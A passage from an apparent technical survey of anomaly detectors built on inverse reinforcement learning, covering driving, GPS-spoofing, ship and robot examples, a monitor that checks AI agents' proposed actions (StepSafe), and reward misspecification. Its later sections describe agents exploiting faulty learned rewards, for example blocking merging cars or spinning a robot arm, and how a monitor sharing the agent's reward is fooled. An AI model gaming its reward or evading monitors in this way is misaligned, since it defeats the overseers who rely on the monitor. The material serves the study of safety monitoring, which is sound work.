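where $k$ is the number of alternatives. A positive value means that the action fits the fraudsters' preferences better than the average alternative. TRAP could not use this comparison, because its reward depends only on the observation and the difference would always be zero.

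### When anomalies are rare

Three quarters of TRAP's alarms were correct in a test where about 44 per cent of trajectories were anomalous. Per 1,000 trajectories, it flagged about 397 of the 440 anomalous ones and 129 of the 560 normal ones, a false alarm rate of 23 per cent.

Anomalies are probably much rarer on real roads. If they made up 1 per cent of trips, then in every 1,000 trips TRAP would catch nine of the ten anomalous ones but also flag about 228 of the 990 normal ones, so about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

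The table repeats this calculation for the two detectors with the next highest F1 scores.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% are anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.902 | 23% | 0.754 | 0.04 |
| Isolation forest | 0.539 | 2.3% | 0.949 | 0.19 |
| LSTM | 0.508 | 3.2% | 0.925 | 0.14 |

Bastola and colleagues argue that recall should come first because a missed anomaly can have severe consequences. This is reasonable if an alarm only saves a recording for someone to check later. But 25 false alarms for every correct one would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the car, and a human supervisor would soon learn to ignore them. In either case, the isolation forest might be the better choice, even though it misses almost half of the anomalies.

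An engineer could also give TRAP a stricter threshold, which would lower both its false alarm rate and its recall. The AUC of 0.90 does not show how much recall would be lost. For half of TRAP's alarms to be correct at the same recall, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 23 per cent to 0.9 per cent. For a detector of rare events, recall at a fixed, low false alarm rate would be a more useful measure than F1 on a test set that is almost half anomalous.

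### Knowing when to intervene

TRAP's training labels record how a trajectory ended. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *StepSafe* that such labels cannot teach a monitor when to act. Their monitor checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending a file, before the agent carries it out. In every unsafe training trajectory, they mark the *signal*, the first step where the risk is visible; the *boundary*, where the agent breaks a rule; and the *last preventable step*, after which it is too late to avoid the harm. Intervention is warranted from the signal to the last preventable step.

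The same distinction applies to cars. Suppose a car starts closing in on the vehicle ahead at step 60 and is too close by step 80. Braking at any point up to step 95 would prevent a collision, but the car crashes at step 100.

| Fragment ends at | TRAP's training label | Should a monitor intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | Crash | No, nothing is wrong yet |
| Step 70 | Crash | Yes |
| Step 98 | Crash | It is too late to help |

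If the vehicle ahead had happened to speed up at step 96, there would have been no crash and the whole trajectory would have counted as safe, even though the driving up to that point was just as dangerous.

With enough data, such luck should average out. Many trajectories look ordinary at step 20 and few of them crash, so a well-trained classifier would give that fragment a low risk and the one at step 70 a higher risk. Outcome labels are also objective and easy to collect, whereas Gu and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to annotate their trajectories. But even a perfect estimate of the crash risk would not show whether intervention could still help, since the risk in the example is highest at step 98, when braking is useless.

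Gu and colleagues use their annotations to vary the monitor's reward by stage. Before the signal, the monitor should let the agent continue. Between the signal and the boundary, it gets the most credit for asking a question and half as much for stopping the agent. At the last preventable step, it gets credit only for stopping the agent. They also pair new unsafe trajectories with harmless ones that differ in one detail, such as a permission, so that the monitor learns when not to intervene.

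On five benchmarks, the resulting monitor scored 53.0 on Youden's J (recall minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points), compared with 46.2 for the best rival open-source monitor. Gu and colleagues changed the training data and the training method together, so this comparison does not show how much the step labels contributed.

For driving, a simulator could supply some of these labels without annotators. It can replay Bastola and colleagues' trajectories with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. An engineer could restart each crash trajectory at successive steps, apply the emergency brake, and record the last step from which the car avoids the collision. The time between TRAP's first alarm and that step would show whether the warning came early enough to be useful.

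## Comparing the agent with what the expert would have done

A low recovered reward can mean that the agent behaved badly, but it can also mean that every option was poor. Suppose aisle A is closed for repairs and the delivery robot has to go through the wet aisle X. Under the entry reward, entering X still scores −2.94, so a threshold of −2 sets off the alarm even though an expert would have had to do the same. A detector can avoid this by comparing the action with the best one available. The shortfall is the action's *regret*:

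$$\text{regret}(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value. With both aisles open, entering X has a regret of 2.94. With A closed, its regret is 0. Potential shaping cancels out of this difference, as it does out of the soft advantage. But regret, too, measures only how good the choice was, so a detector based on it would stay silent while the robot drove onto the wet floor.

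Regret must also be comparable across situations. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024), which ranks a robot's interactions by regret to find its worst failures, points out that rewards are seldom calibrated well enough for this. It therefore converts rewards into probabilities, with exponentially more probability for better decisions, and calculates regret from those. In one pair of scenes, the converted regrets were 0.56 and 0.34, which put the scenes in a sensible order when ordinary regret had not. The drawback for safety is that the conversion compresses large differences. With two options, the worse one has a probability of 0.7 per cent if the reward gap is 5 and practically zero if the gap is 50, so a serious mistake and a catastrophic one have nearly the same regret.

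### A learned cost for normal driving

*Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2023) compares whole stretches of driving with the best alternative. False GPS signals can mislead a self-driving car about its position and make it steer off the road. The paper's detector checks whether the trajectory that the car's positioning system reports looks like normal driving, rather than examining the signals.

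The cost of a trajectory $s$ is $\theta \cdot f(s,u)$, where $u$ describes the starting conditions and the surroundings, such as the position of the car ahead. The seven features in $f$ measure departures from the speed limit, acceleration, closeness to the car ahead, and four aspects of steering and sideways motion. Yang and colleagues learn the weights $\theta$ by maximum entropy IRL, with a shortcut. The gradient requires the average features of all the trajectories the model considers possible, and they use the features of the cheapest one instead:

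$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(s_j^{\theta}, u_j) - \bar f_E$$

Here $s_j^{\theta}$ is the lowest-cost trajectory from the start of demonstration $j$, and $\bar f_E$ is the feature average over the $m$ demonstrations. The experts' average comes second because $\theta$ contains weights for costs instead of rewards.

The shortcut leaves the scale of the cost undetermined, because doubling all the weights does not change which trajectory has the lowest cost. The scale does not matter here, since none of the features Yang and colleagues pass to their classifier depends on it.

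### Cost ratio, normality score and path distance

For every observed trajectory, the detector computes the cheapest trajectory from the same start, restarting every two seconds from the position and speed the car reports. Let $c_t$ be the observed cost at step $t$ and $c_t^*$ the cost of the optimal trajectory. The *objective ratio* compares their running totals:

$$OR = \max_t \frac{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} c_\tau}{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} c_\tau^*}$$

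The *normality score* here differs from Oh and Iyengar's, because it compares each step only with the same trajectory up to that point. It also uses costs, so high scores are the suspicious ones:

$$NS = \max_t \frac{c_t - \text{mean}(c_1,\dots,c_t)}{\text{std}(c_1,\dots,c_t)}$$

The *displacement error* is the average distance between the observed positions $p_i$ and the predicted positions $p_i^*$ over a horizon of $T$ steps:

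$$ED = \max_t \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} \lVert p_i - p_i^* \rVert$$

Three invented trajectories of four steps show how the two cost features differ.

| | Observed costs | Optimal costs | Objective ratio | Normality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden swerve on an empty road | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| Truck cuts in, driver responds well | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
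| Bad driving throughout | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.00 | 0.71 |

Because the normality score ignores the optimal cost, it penalises the driver who meets the truck, whereas the objective ratio does not. The normality score also gives its lowest value to the driver who is bad throughout. In the objective ratio, however, a long run of good steps dilutes the bad steps that follow. Five steps at four times the optimal cost raise the ratio to 2.5 if they come after five good steps, but only to 1.14 if they come after a hundred.

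A decision tree makes the final decision by applying a series of thresholds to the three features. It learns these thresholds from labelled examples of normal and attacked trajectories.

### Path distance did the separating

Yang and colleagues took 78 normal trajectories from recordings of city and highway driving, and learned the cost from 51 of them. They simulated attacks to get 88 abnormal trajectories. They included lane changes in the normal set because the attacks also move the car sideways.

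On complete test trajectories, the detector raised 2 false alarms in 23 normal cases (8.7 per cent) and missed 1 attack in 27 (3.7 per cent). With so few cases, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 28 per cent. The error counts were the same when the detector ran online, checking each trajectory every half second. It recognised the attacks after 12.7 seconds on average, 16.0 seconds before they would have taken the car off the road. But if the normal trajectories were about as long as the attacks, two false alarms in 23 would be about eleven an hour.

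Yang and colleagues' most informative result is a pair of scatter plots. With all three features, the normal and attacked trajectories form separate groups. When they remove the displacement error, leaving only the two features computed from the recovered cost, the groups mix and the classifier has difficulty telling them apart. In the one attack whose cost they plot over time, the cost moved well away from the optimum only when the attack was about to succeed.

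The choice of driving features may explain this. None of the seven measures the distance from the centre of the lane, so driving straight along the pavement receives the same penalty as driving straight along the road. A smooth sideways drift also receives little penalty, although it takes the car away from the predicted path.

IRL still contributes to the displacement error, because the predicted path comes from the learned cost. On average, that path was 0.76 metres from the real one. Yang and colleagues report that learned predictors such as an LSTM were less accurate, but they did not test a detector that gets its path from such a predictor. They also did not give error rates for detection using the displacement error alone, so it is unclear whether the cost features helped at all.

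### Errors in the comparison

Yang and colleagues traced one of the false alarms to their public map, which gave the wrong direction for a stretch of road. The "optimal" trajectory therefore followed a road that wasn't there, and the real car appeared to deviate from it. They expect a more detailed map to solve the problem. In the missed attack, the car's heading changed at about the same rate as in normal driving. Heading rate is a key feature of the learned cost, so the attacked trajectory looked ordinary.

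Weaker attacks were harder to detect, but also less dangerous. When Yang and colleagues halved the sideways shift, the detector missed 2 of 27 attacks. When they reduced the shift to a fifth, the detector missed 10, but the final shift was only 18 centimetres and the car stayed in its lane. This is one of the few tests in which the anomalies are directly connected to harm, because an attack counts as successful only if it creates a hazard.

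The other data set comes from a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In the attacks, a connected car broadcasts a false position and triggers a collision warning in another car. Yang and colleagues used 841 real trajectories, 182 of which were used to learn the cost, and 809 simulated attacks. On complete trajectories, the detector raised 1 false alarm in 252 and missed 5 attacks in 243. Online, it raised 2 false alarms and missed no attacks. It detected attacks an average of 0.8 seconds before they succeeded, which may be enough time for software to discard a message but hardly enough for a driver to react. An earlier poster by Yang and colleagues reports similar results for a third set of recordings, with 2 false alarms in 49 and 1 missed attack in 35.

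These error rates are much lower than in the first test, but the task was also clearer because every attack faked a lane change, which is forbidden in the roundabout. One of the online false alarms was for a real car that averaged 3.5 metres per second, which is very rare there. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that the detector could find abnormal driving too, but a slow car in a roundabout, though unusual, is probably not unsafe.

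### Detection without known attacks

The decision tree learns from attacked trajectories, so Yang and colleagues accept that the detector works only for known attacks. Some of the same researchers then tried to remove this limit in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection on Intersection Movement Assist using One-Class Classification* (Ying, Feng and colleagues, 2023). They trained a network on normal trajectories from the same roundabout, using random points as the abnormal class. The network takes simple driving measurements, such as average sideways speed and the largest heading rate, and uses no recovered cost or predicted path.

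On complete trajectories, this detector raised 8 false alarms in 1,539 (0.5 per cent) and missed 2 attacks in 490 (0.4 per cent). Online, it raised 14 false alarms and detected all 314 attacks about half a second before they succeeded. However, the online test excluded the fastest attacks because it required trajectories of at least five time steps. Attack data also influenced the choice of measurements the detector used. Ying and colleagues started with ten and kept the five that gave the highest accuracy on the test set, which contained the attacks.

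The attacks differ from those in the earlier roundabout test, so the error rates are not directly comparable. But a detector without IRL did about as well on the same road, which suggests IRL was not essential there.

*WIP* (Ying, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a report on work in progress, trained classifiers on two known kinds of attack and tested them on six others, all in simulation. The classifiers recognised all 2,957 trajectories from the unfamiliar attacks. Two of the three classifiers also made no errors on the known attacks or on 203 normal trajectories, using only the average speed and the variability of the heading rate. The simulated attacks were probably easy to recognise, since two such simple measurements were enough for a perfect score. These classifiers do not use a recovered cost either.

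### Action values from a cloned policy

Ying and colleagues gave up the comparison with an expert. Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, keep it but do without IRL. They use behaviour cloning to train a network that predicts the expert's next action from the steps so far. Such a network first computes a number $q(s,a)$ for each action and then turns the numbers into probabilities. OIL-AD treats the numbers as action values, and their average under the policy as the value of the state:

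$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp q(s,a')}, \qquad v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)$$

The detector computes two features over a sliding window of recent steps. *Action optimality* measures how far the values of the agent's actions fall below those of the best actions, and is 0 if the agent always takes the best one. For the delivery robot, entering X contributes −2.94, the negative of its regret. *Sequential association* measures whether the state values rise over time, using Spearman's rank correlation between the values and the time steps. It is 1 if the values rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step. For example, values of 1, 2, 4 and 3 give 0.8.

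An isolation forest then learns which combinations of the two features are normal, and OIL-AD flags windows that fall outside that region.

Cloning alone does not determine the sequential association, because adding 5 to every action value in one state raises that state's value by 5 without changing the action probabilities. A reward recovered from demonstrations has the same ambiguity. OIL-AD removes some of it by assuming that state values rise along every normal trajectory, and a second objective later in training pushes the network towards such values.

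### When values should rise

Wang and colleagues prove a condition under which this assumption is correct. In an environment without random events, the value of a state on the optimal path is $v(s_t) = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1})$, where $r_{t+1}$ is the next reward. The value therefore does not fall from one state to the next as long as $r_{t+1} \le (1-\gamma)\, v(s_{t+1})$, or, written out,

$$r_{t+1} \le (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=t+2}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-2}\, r_k$$

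The condition holds if the agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches its destination. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is −2.71 with three steps to go, −1.90 with two and −1 with one. The condition fails if the agent gains 1 at every step, like a security robot that earns a reward for each minute of safe patrol until its shift ends. The values are then 2.71, 1.90 and 1, so they fall even when the agent behaves perfectly, and OIL-AD's training would push the network towards the wrong order.

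The condition can also fail when the optimal path includes a step with a negative reward. If the rewards are 0, −5 and 0, the values are −4.5, −5 and 0. The value falls at first, although the agent has made no mistake, because discounting no longer reduces the penalty once the agent reaches it. Random events can have a similar effect. For example, a truck that pulls out in front of a good driver lowers the value of the driver's state. Sequential association can therefore misclassify a hard situation as bad behaviour. Action optimality is better at avoiding this error.

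In *Detecting Anomalous Agent Decision Sequences Based on Offline Imitation Learning* (2024), a shorter account of the method, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true state values cannot be computed without the transition probabilities or access to the environment. They use the rising values as an approximation, which they checked by comparing OIL-AD's values with the true ones in a simple taxi simulation. The rank correlation was 0.997 for expert trajectories and 0.708 for trajectories with six random actions. The higher figure is weak evidence because OIL-AD trains its values to rise along expert trajectories, the true values in a task of this kind normally rise too, and any two rising sequences have a rank correlation of 1. The lower figure is more informative and suggests that the network learned something about progress towards the goal.

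### Results by environment

Wang and colleagues tested OIL-AD on a simulated moon lander, taxis in Chengdu and ships off Australia. Some anomalies came from less skilled agents or artificial detours, and others were trajectories disturbed by random actions or noise. The table gives F1 scores. "Cloning only" means OIL-AD without the training objective for rising values.

| Environment | Anomaly | OIL-AD | Best rival | Cloning only |
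|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | Less skilled agents | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Moon lander | Noise | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Taxis | Detours | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Taxis | Random actions | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Ships | Detours | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Ships | Noise | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

OIL-AD was best throughout, and the objective for rising values improved it in every row. But its scores fell sharply as normal behaviour became more varied. The moon lander had one goal, the taxis had three destinations and followed a road network, and the ships could cross open water to any number of destinations. For the ships' detours, precision was 0.29 and recall 0.64. With one trajectory in eleven anomalous, these figures imply that about 16 per cent of normal trajectories were wrongly flagged. Wang and colleagues also tuned every method for the best F1, which requires labelled anomalies that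 a real operator may not have.

Some of the difficulty with ships may come from the weather, which OIL-AD does not take into account. A captain steering around a storm appears to be making a detour. *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* gives OIL-AD the wave height, wind speed and wind direction, and lets the network adjust their influence according to how rare the conditions are. In a new test with artificial detours, F1 rose from 0.524 to 0.595 and the false alarm rate fell from 12.0 to 9.7 per cent.

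Most of that gain came from how the weather was used, since a version that ignored its rarity already reached an F1 of 0.577 and a false alarm rate of 9.8 per cent. Adding the weather to the other inputs did not improve F1. All the methods did worse in the rarest fifth of conditions, where the best one scored 0.547. This matters because a ship's bad decisions are most dangerous in storms. The best method's false alarm rate was no higher in these conditions, so it probably missed more of the detours.

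### Whether cloning is enough

Action optimality, like the soft advantage, is the same for every recovered reward that fits the expert's policy, and a cloned policy can supply it. If the records are plentiful and the monitored agent works under the same conditions, IRL adds nothing to this feature.

Sequential association, by contrast, compares the values of different states. In *Online Trajectory Anomaly Detection Based on Intention Orientation*, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2023) took those values from a reward recovered by IRL, and reported F1 scores up to 18.1 per cent better than comparable methods. A year later, OIL-AD replaced the recovered reward with the assumption that values rise. Its published tests include no detector based on IRL, not even the group's own, so they do not show whether the replacement reduced accuracy.

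The group later returned to a form of IRL, inverse Q-learning, which learns action values directly from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' 2025 detector for long journeys uses it to judge an agent's choice of subgoals. The detector had F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.96 on taxi and ship data, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for OIL-AD. Inverse Q-learning may not be the reason for the higher scores, because the two detectors differ in many other ways and Wang and colleagues did not try a cloned policy for the subgoals.

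They tested the two parts of their detector separately, and the taxi results resemble those of Yang and colleagues. The action values alone scored 0.98 on taxis that switched routes but failed completely on small detours between subgoals, because they don't depend on the path between subgoals. A model that checks only the path scored 0.96 on the small detours and 0.56 on the switches. Together they scored 0.94 and 0.91. Action values and path distance thus detect different faults, and combining them slightly lowers the score on the faults that each part detects best.

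A recovered reward is most useful in situations that the records do not cover. Suppose that A was open on all the recorded trips and has just closed. A cloned policy would still predict that the robot enters A on 95 per cent of trips and would count X as a mistake. A planner with a recovered reward and an up-to-date map would find that X is the only route and give it a regret of 0. Yang and colleagues' detector plans in this way, which may be why 51 trajectories were enough to learn its cost, whereas OIL-AD trained on between 1,291 and 8,000. But the planner depends on the map. If nobody adds the closure to the map, the planner will give X a regret of 2.94 even though it was the only route.

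## How a wrong reward makes a dangerous state look normal

The closed aisle missing from the map caused a false alarm. If the missing information concerns a hazard, the detector can fail to raise an alarm. A dangerous state can also get an ordinary reward because the experts never came near it, because the engineer misjudged how experts choose, or because the danger came with a large benefit. The most difficult case is an agent trained on the same reward that the detector uses. More demonstrations would correct only some of these errors.

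### A hazard that the records leave out

Suppose the delivery robot's experts avoided aisle X because its floor was wet. The records don't include the floor's condition, so inverse reinforcement learning assigns the weight of −2.94 to a recorded feature, "enters X". Then someone mops up the spill in aisle X and causes a new one in aisle A.

| | Floor now | Recovered reward | Alarm at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
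| At S, enter A | Wet | 0 | No |
| At S, enter X | Dry | −2.94 | Yes |

The detector would stop the robot on the dry route and let it take the wet one. Regret and the soft advantage would produce the same error, because both depend on the same incomplete description of the state.

Researchers call this kind of mistake *causal confusion*. Tien, He and colleagues studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair, fitted a reward network to the labels much as T-REX does, and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

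In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. When the reward network had no information about the food, the policy trained on its reward brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and only 4 per cent of attempts succeeded. When the reward network had that information, 97 per cent succeeded. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without any input about the food, so the failures came from the learned reward rather than from the policy's lack of information. A monitor that used the faulty reward could classify an empty spoon at the patient's mouth as a successful feeding.

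A network can learn the wrong reward even when the right variable is recorded. In nearly all of the training trajectories, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar confusion in the video game *CoinRun*, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

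Inputs that do not affect the true reward add to the problem. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm has to reach a target. The more of these inputs the reward network had, such as joint speeds, the worse the resulting policy performed.

Another 10,000 trips with the spill in X would not help the delivery robot, because "wet" and "enters X" would still always occur together. Trips with the spill in different places would help only if the records also showed whether the floor was wet. Suppose that each aisle is wet half the time and the experts enter the wet one on 5 per cent of trips, so they enter X on half of all trips. If the records leave out the floor's condition, the weight on "enters X" is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and the alarm never goes off in either aisle. If the records include it, the weight of −2.94 applies to entering whichever aisle is wet.

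Tien and colleagues found that increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 per cent in the feeding task, but only from 0 to 1 per cent in a task where the robot scratches a patient's itch. Performance in the scratching task improved greatly when they gave the reward network another input that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

### Places the experts never went

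The recovered reward is an extrapolation in states that the demonstrations do not cover, and it can be higher for a hazard than for anything the experts did. For example, all the demonstrations might come from robots with a speed limiter and two settings, 1 and 2 metres per second, where the experts chose the faster setting 95 per cent of the time. If the reward depends only on speed and is proportional to it, its weight is $\ln(95/5) = 2.94$ per metre per second. A robot without a limiter driving through the warehouse at 5 metres per second would then get a reward of 14.7, compared with 5.9 for the experts' usual speed.

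Now suppose the experts' robots had offered the third setting and the experts had never used it. Fitting the model to their average speed of only 1.95 metres per second would give a weight of −0.30. Driving at 5 metres per second would then correctly get the lowest reward, −1.5, although 1 metre per second would wrongly rate above 2 because a reward proportional to speed is too simple. When experts could drive faster but don't, their choice is evidence about the danger, even if they never drive at the dangerous speed.

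Testing a reward on familiar states may not reveal that it extrapolates badly. Tien and colleagues compared two reward networks for the same task, using a distance that ignores scale and potential shaping and is 0 for equivalent rewards. On the training states, the larger network was slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.210 versus 0.233. On the states visited by policies trained on these rewards, it was further away, at 0.707 versus 0.598. This is only one comparison, but it shows that choosing the network that fits the training states more closely could produce a less accurate detector.

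Whether more demonstrations help depends on where they come from. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much the expert's behaviour would change if part of the reward changed. Changing the reward in states the expert cannot reach would not affect that behaviour, so no number of demonstrations with the limiter on can show what the experts think of 5 metres per second.

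Their method lets the learner try each environment in a fixed set and choose the one where the next demonstration should add the most information. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Their guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it would not cover a wet floor that the features leave out. In environments outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the expert gives.

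When the experts can reach a hazard but rarely do, adding demonstrations helps slowly. It would take about 3,000 trips, instead of 100, to have a roughly 95 per cent chance of telling experts who enter X once in 1,000 trips from those who almost never enter it.

### A wrong model of the expert

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless under three common models of how experts choose. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that the expert picks an action grows exponentially with the action's value, calculated as if the expert will act optimally afterwards. The maximum entropy model is similar, but its values allow for later deviations from optimal behaviour. In the third model, the expert is strictly optimal.

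| Assumed model | The recovered reward ranks all policies correctly if | It has the right best policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Only the assumed randomness is wrong | The expert takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes |
| Maximum entropy | Only the assumed randomness is wrong | No simple rule |
| Strict optimality | Never | Never |

The condition in the top right allows the expert's mistakes to follow almost any pattern. But it fails for the forklift drivers, because they most often reverse without looking.

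None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor. Suppose that skipping a brake check saves a driver time worth 2 and leads to damage two steps later. Impatient drivers with a discount factor of 0.5 weigh that damage at a quarter of its full penalty. If they skip the check half the time, the time saved must equal the discounted penalty, so the full penalty is $2/0.25 = 8$. An engineer who knows what the time is worth but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would calculate $2/0.81 \approx 2.5$, less than a third of the true penalty.

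An error in the transition probabilities can have the same effect. If a fast robot slips once in 100 times, a penalty of 1 for driving fast is equivalent to a penalty of 100 for slipping, but an engineer who thinks it slips once in 10 times would recover a slipping penalty of only 10.

Those errors are large, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even tiny errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities rule out a useful guarantee about the recovered reward. The paper defines the distance between two rewards as 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, and with either kind of error, nobody can guarantee that the recovered reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

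Their explanation uses an environment where the agent can go from a start state to an end state either directly or through a middle state. They modify an arbitrary reward by adding $0.9x$ for entering the middle state and subtracting $x$ for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is potential shaping, so demonstrations cannot rule out the new reward. With a factor of 0.89, the route through the middle gains $0.9x - 0.89x = 0.01x$. If that route was originally worse than the direct one by 1, any $x$ above 100 makes it look better.

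However, this is a worst case. An $x$ of 100 is implausible when the routes differ by only 1, and an IRL method that favours small rewards would avoid it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could weaken their negative results, as long as the restricted set still contains the true reward. So a slightly wrong discount factor is probably less dangerous in practice than the theorem suggests.

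More reassuringly, Villin and colleagues also show that their guarantees still hold when the expert departs from the assumed model, with an extra error proportional to how much worse than optimal the expert is. The extra error is therefore small if the expert makes only small mistakes, but it can be large if the expert habitually makes a serious one.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether IRL could learn both the reward and the model of the expert from the same behaviour. They split behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. If the planner can be anything, every reward is compatible with every behaviour. For example, a driver who wants to avoid collisions and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants collisions but always chooses the action least likely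 to cause one.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a computer program that describes them. An explanation in which the driver wants nothing and follows fixed rules would be even simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that observation alone cannot supply. Observing the same people in more environments does not remove this need.

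Drivers clearly don't want collisions, but it is less clear why the forklift drivers reverse blind. They may think the time saved is worth the risk, or they may dislike the risk and have fallen into a bad habit. Recordings of their driving fit both explanations. Blind reversing should get a normal reward if they accept the risk, and a low one if it is a bad habit. An IRL method that treats frequent behaviour as good assumes that they accept the risk, so it gives blind reversing a normal reward.

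More demonstrations do not correct a wrong model of the expert, and Skalse and Abate's results already assume unlimited data. But more data do help when the experts are nearly indifferent between X and A. If they took X on 49 of 100 trips, the recovered weight would be −0.04, and switching two trips from A to X would make it positive.

Data from tasks where the reward is already known could help more. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on such tasks and learning from these examples how to infer rewards from behaviour. For example, a forklift course with published penalties for not looking would show how often drivers fail to look even when they want to.

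The experts may also improve during the recording. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model imperfect people assumed their behaviour stays the same over time. If all five trips through X were among the first 20 recorded, the experts probably learned to avoid X by the end. The overall figure of 5 per cent would then understate how bad they now think it is.

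### A benefit that hides the danger

A detector can miss a hazard even if the recovered reward is exactly the one the experts acted on. Suppose a step brings the robot much closer to its goal, worth +3, and takes it past an unprotected drop, worth −2.5. The total is +0.5, the same as for a safe step that makes a little progress. A threshold or classifier that uses only the total cannot tell the two steps apart. Averaging over a trajectory can also hide a bad step among good ones.

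In a traffic simulation from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), a policy controlled cars that were trying to merge onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Larger policy networks learned to stop these cars before they merged, so that the more numerous cars on the highway did not have to slow down. If ten cars average 20 metres per second during a merge, stopping one of them and letting the other nine travel at 25 raises the average to 22.5, so the reward improves even though one car is stuck.

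More demonstrations would help estimate the +3 and the −2.5 more accurately, but the total would still be +0.5. Monitoring the hazard term separately would be better, since its value of −2.5 is below a threshold of −2. This is easy if the reward is a weighted sum of features and one of them describes the hazard. If the reward is a neural network that returns only the total, the hazard term can't be read from its output, which is one reason to learn safety limits separately as constraints.

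Monitoring the two rewards separately also requires demonstrations in which the robot makes fast progress without passing the drop, or passes the drop without making fast progress. If the two always occur together, rewards of +3 for progress and −2.5 for the drop fit the records no better than +0.5 and 0, because both pairs add up to +0.5.

### An agent trained on the detector's reward

Training an agent on a reward recovered by IRL pushes the agent towards whatever that reward overrates. This is a problem if an engineer also uses the reward for monitoring, as they may do because they already have it. Suppose the reward is correct except in a few dangerous states, where it is much too high. In 10,000 steps by an unrelated agent, 1,000 good steps and 10 dangerous ones might get high scores, so 99 per cent of the high scores would belong to good steps. An agent trained to maximise the reward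 could spend most of its time in the dangerous states, and a high score would then be a reason for suspicion.

The policies that Tien and colleagues trained show how serious this problem can be. The table compares a policy trained on the reward learned from the largest set of comparisons with one trained on the true reward. Each cell gives the learned-reward policy's figure first.

| Task | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
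|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards ranked new pairs of trajectories correctly 93 to 98 per cent of the time when the pairs were like those used in training. But in all three tasks, they gave the worse policy the higher score. In the reaching task, that policy folded the arm and spun it very fast, because high joint speeds had been slightly more common in good training trajectories. A detector using this reward would have rated the spinning arm as more normal than an arm that reached its target.

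In 2022, Pan and colleagues studied how this problem grows with the agent's abilities. They wrote nine faulty rewards by hand, instead of recovering them, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others measured a goal in too few places or replaced it with something similar, such as average speed instead of commuting time.

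With five of the nine faulty rewards, the agents' true reward fell, typically as their networks grew. In four of these cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. For example, larger networks began to block merging cars. Tests on a smaller agent would therefore have given little warning. Checking the correlation between the faulty and true rewards would not have been enough to reveal the problem either, because it was positive in most cases.

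Pan and colleagues also created a benchmark called Polynomaly to test whether a detector could identify the bad policies. The detector receives a trusted policy of moderate quality and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. Their detectors compare the action probabilities of the trusted policy and the policy being classified in the same states, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, two measures of how much probability distributions differ. They then take either the average or the range of this difference over a run. The first three columns of figures give the AUC.

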